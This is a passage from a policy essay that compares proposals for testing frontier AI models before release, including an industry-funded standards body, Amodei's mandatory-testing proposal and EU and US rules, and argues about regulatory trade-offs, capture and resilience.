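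In late September, the companies still had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does some testing but may lack the resources for more. They also had not settled who could join. According to 李, the working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. The published accounts don't explain who would fund SAFA, but without a government partner, the money would presumably come mostly from its members.

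FINRA is a misleading model for a body like SAFA. American law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker it expels loses that business. FINRA can also fine its members, and the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. A developer that disliked SAFA's verdict could leave and keep selling its model, unless customers or a government required membership.

| Scheme | Who pays the tester | Who can refuse the test | What follows a failure |
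|---|---|---|---|
| UL 3115 | The maker | Any maker | The product gets no mark, but the maker can sell it |
| Hassabis's plan, at first | Mostly the industry | Any developer | No stated penalty |
| Hassabis's plan, later | Mostly the industry | Nobody releasing a frontier model in the US | The developer can't release the model there |
| SAFA, as reported | Unannounced; probably its members | Any developer, without a law | Undecided |
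| Amodei's proposal | Unspecified | Nobody whose model exceeds a set amount of computing power | The government can block or reverse the release |

SAFA could still do some good. A common format for incident reports would help outsiders compare companies, and a list of accredited auditors would help a pharmacy tell a rigorous evaluation from a lenient one. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already do more safety work than most of their competitors. SAFA would help most by raising standards at the other companies, which have the least reason to join.

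Existing standards also fit AI poorly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford comparison of companies' safety frameworks with international standards, found that the standards are often abstract, not designed for frontier AI, and too slow to change. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, a project that aims to turn such standards into criteria that outside testers can check.

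AI companies continue to sign safety pledges. The White House commitment of September 29 relies partly on companies' internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. Stronger internal controls would help only if executives listened to the people running them. In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to ten more principles, named after Dumfries House in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

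### Amodei's proposal for binding rules

In June 2026, a month before Hassabis's essay, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for a law that no leading developer could opt out of. His company, Anthropic, published a legislative proposal alongside the essay. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party in four areas:

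- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over AI systems; and
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

The government could block a release if it judged from these tests that the risk was unacceptable. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

Amodei compares the most capable models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. His main regulatory template is the Federal Aviation Administration, which must be satisfied that a new aircraft design meets safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it, and which can ground the aircraft later if a fault appears.

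The testers in Amodei's scheme could be government staff or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. METR or UL Solutions might therefore run the same tests on the same model under his plan as under a voluntary one, but under his plan the developer couldn't refuse the tests or release the model after a bad result.

Mandatory rules matter most for catastrophic risks and harm to third parties, where cautious companies can lose ground to competitors. A rule that binds all the leading developers removes much of this disadvantage, at least among companies the law can reach.

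Hassabis and Amodei disagree less than the comparison of FINRA with the FAA suggests, since Hassabis also wants tests to become mandatory. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they differ mainly on timing and control. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day, while Hassabis would start with an industry-funded body and voluntary tests. Hassabis's approach gives testers time to find out whether their methods work. But it lets the least careful developers skip the tests until they become mandatory, and the government has declined to take part in the first stage.

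Both plans focus on release, which is too late to catch dangers that arise inside a company, such as the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Amodei called for evaluators with employee-like access, who would be better placed to notice such dangers.

### What a regulator can know

Amodei accepts much of the case against regulation. He cites an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs and so write burdensome, ineffective rules. AI companies have the models, the training data and most of the specialists, and they can see problems in their systems long before an official hears of them.

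Aviation has the same difficulty. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees. It did not fully understand a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. But the agency had the power to ground the aircraft, and it did so for 20 months, though it acted later than many other countries.

One reply is that a regulator can test the result without choosing the precautions. An official doesn't need to know how best to train a model to find out whether it helps testers design a pathogen. This works for dangers that testers can measure, but much less well for loss of control, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest. A private standards body would have the same trouble, so this is a reason to be modest about all testing rather than to prefer SAFA.

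The accuracy a test needs depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and the test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time but fails a safe one 10% of the time. A regulator that blocked every model that failed would block an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about 70% of its blocks would be mistakes. If delaying a safe model cost $1 billion, these mistakes would cost $1.9 billion a year. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the rule would be worthwhile only if a dangerous model would otherwise do more than about $2.4 billion of harm.

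Few models would do that much harm through bad medical advice, but a cyberattack of the size Amodei fears could do a hundred times as much. This supports his decision to limit the blocking power to four areas. He is far more worried about regulators being overcautious with the products that AI will help create. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants agencies to prepare for faster approvals.

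A model held back for even a year would be out of date, but the 30 days in Hassabis's plan would be too short for work like Apollo Research's four-month assessment at OpenAI or the laboratory trial of biological risk that Anthropic supported. Regulators would probably have to rely on quick tests at release and slower studies afterward that could lead to a recall.

### Rules written too early

A law can also target the wrong risks. Amodei writes, from experience with Anthropic's own safety framework, that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that hardly matter are very likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its framework in a few weeks, but Congress may need years to amend a statute.

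For that reason he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, and Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He now thinks the risks have become clear enough to regulate, mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed about AI's abilities in cyberattacks. That evidence is convincing for cybersecurity, but for biological weapons and loss of control he writes only that serious risks may follow soon.

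California's transparency law already shows how a technical definition can become outdated. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. The definition would exclude such models. Amodei's proposal also relies on a computing threshold and could have the same problem. Hassabis's benchmarks, which measure what a model can do, would probably stay useful longer.

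Lawmakers can reduce the danger by letting a regulator update the details. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, the regulator sets safety standards using advice from industry, government and independent researchers. If an imminent threat develops faster than the standards can be updated, the government can use an emergency power to intervene, and a court promptly reviews its decision. The blueprint would never let standards fall below a level already set. This protects them from lobbying, but it could also preserve requirements that turned out to be useless, as Amodei warns. A better rule might let the regulator drop a requirement if it published evidence that doing so would not increase the risk.

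### Who gains from the rules

Compliance can cost a small company proportionally far more than a large one. If an outside assessment costs $5 million, a startup with $20 million in revenue spends 25% of that revenue, while a company with $20 billion spends 0.025%. A costly rule could therefore protect the leading developers from competition.

Amodei and Hassabis both address this by exempting less capable models. A university or a startup that builds on someone else's model would normally be exempt, while a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to have it tested. But a newcomer under weaker limits may win customers by taking less care, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model of competition. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would reduce this risk by covering the newcomer as soon as its model became dangerous.

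Critics also distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." The suspicion is reasonable because companies allowed to agree on a slower pace might also agree on prices, or set technical requirements that suit their own products. Open-source developers have a similar worry about SAFA, since its founders would help decide which models need assessment and what counts as passing.

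But opponents of regulation have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and could lose sales if those developers slowed down, and Meta would have to submit its own models to the tests. Lawmakers will learn more by checking what a proposal does than by guessing its sponsors' motives. They could, for example, allow companies to discuss safety tests but not prices, with a public official in the room. Self-interest is also a stronger objection to a private body that the leading companies control than to a public regulator, although companies can capture regulators too.

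A government might abuse the power to block models. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the administration could have used such a power to punish the company by stopping its next release. To reduce this risk, Amodei proposes limiting the power to his four areas and adding protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Court review would help, but a model can lose much of its value while judges consider the case, so an independent agency would be safer than one that answers directly to the White House.

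### Resilience and institutional reform

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want governments to do more than supervise developers. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will soon remake society and the defense of the status quo. They write that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

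They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm, as the most neglected defense against AI's risks. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack whichever model the attacker used. A bank that delays unusual transfers can save a customer's money even if the scam message came from a model its maker never tested. These defenses also work against downloaded models, which regulators cannot recall.

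The argument for resilience is a good reply to anyone who expects testing to solve everything, but it doesn't support leaving safety to the market. AI companies have little reason to pay for a hospital's backups or a bank's fraud checks, and a poor hospital may be unable to afford backups itself. Hospitals can survive a cyberattack if they keep offline records, but they would find an engineered pandemic much harder to cope with. For a danger like that, stopping a model before release could do far more good than preparing for the consequences.

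### What governments can do now

The European Union already has some of the powers that Amodei wants. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). But the AI Act does not require providers to get the Commission's approval before they release a model, so the Commission would usually act after the model was on sale.

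The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, after both companies disclosed hacking incidents over the summer. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the testing that led to such incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over models on the market but much weaker ones over models still in development.

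No U.S. federal law requires AI developers to have their models tested before release. A White House body has told leading developers to hire outside auditors by December 31. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to give September's commitments legal force. California's transparency law requires large developers to report serious safety incidents. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let any official block a model.

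Congress has several draft AI bills. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. Overriding state laws would give companies one set of rules, but if the federal rules were weak, it could remove the only binding rules American developers now face at home. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges strong AI legislation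 much more likely as a result, though President Trump, who opposed such legislation as recently as September, would still have to sign it.
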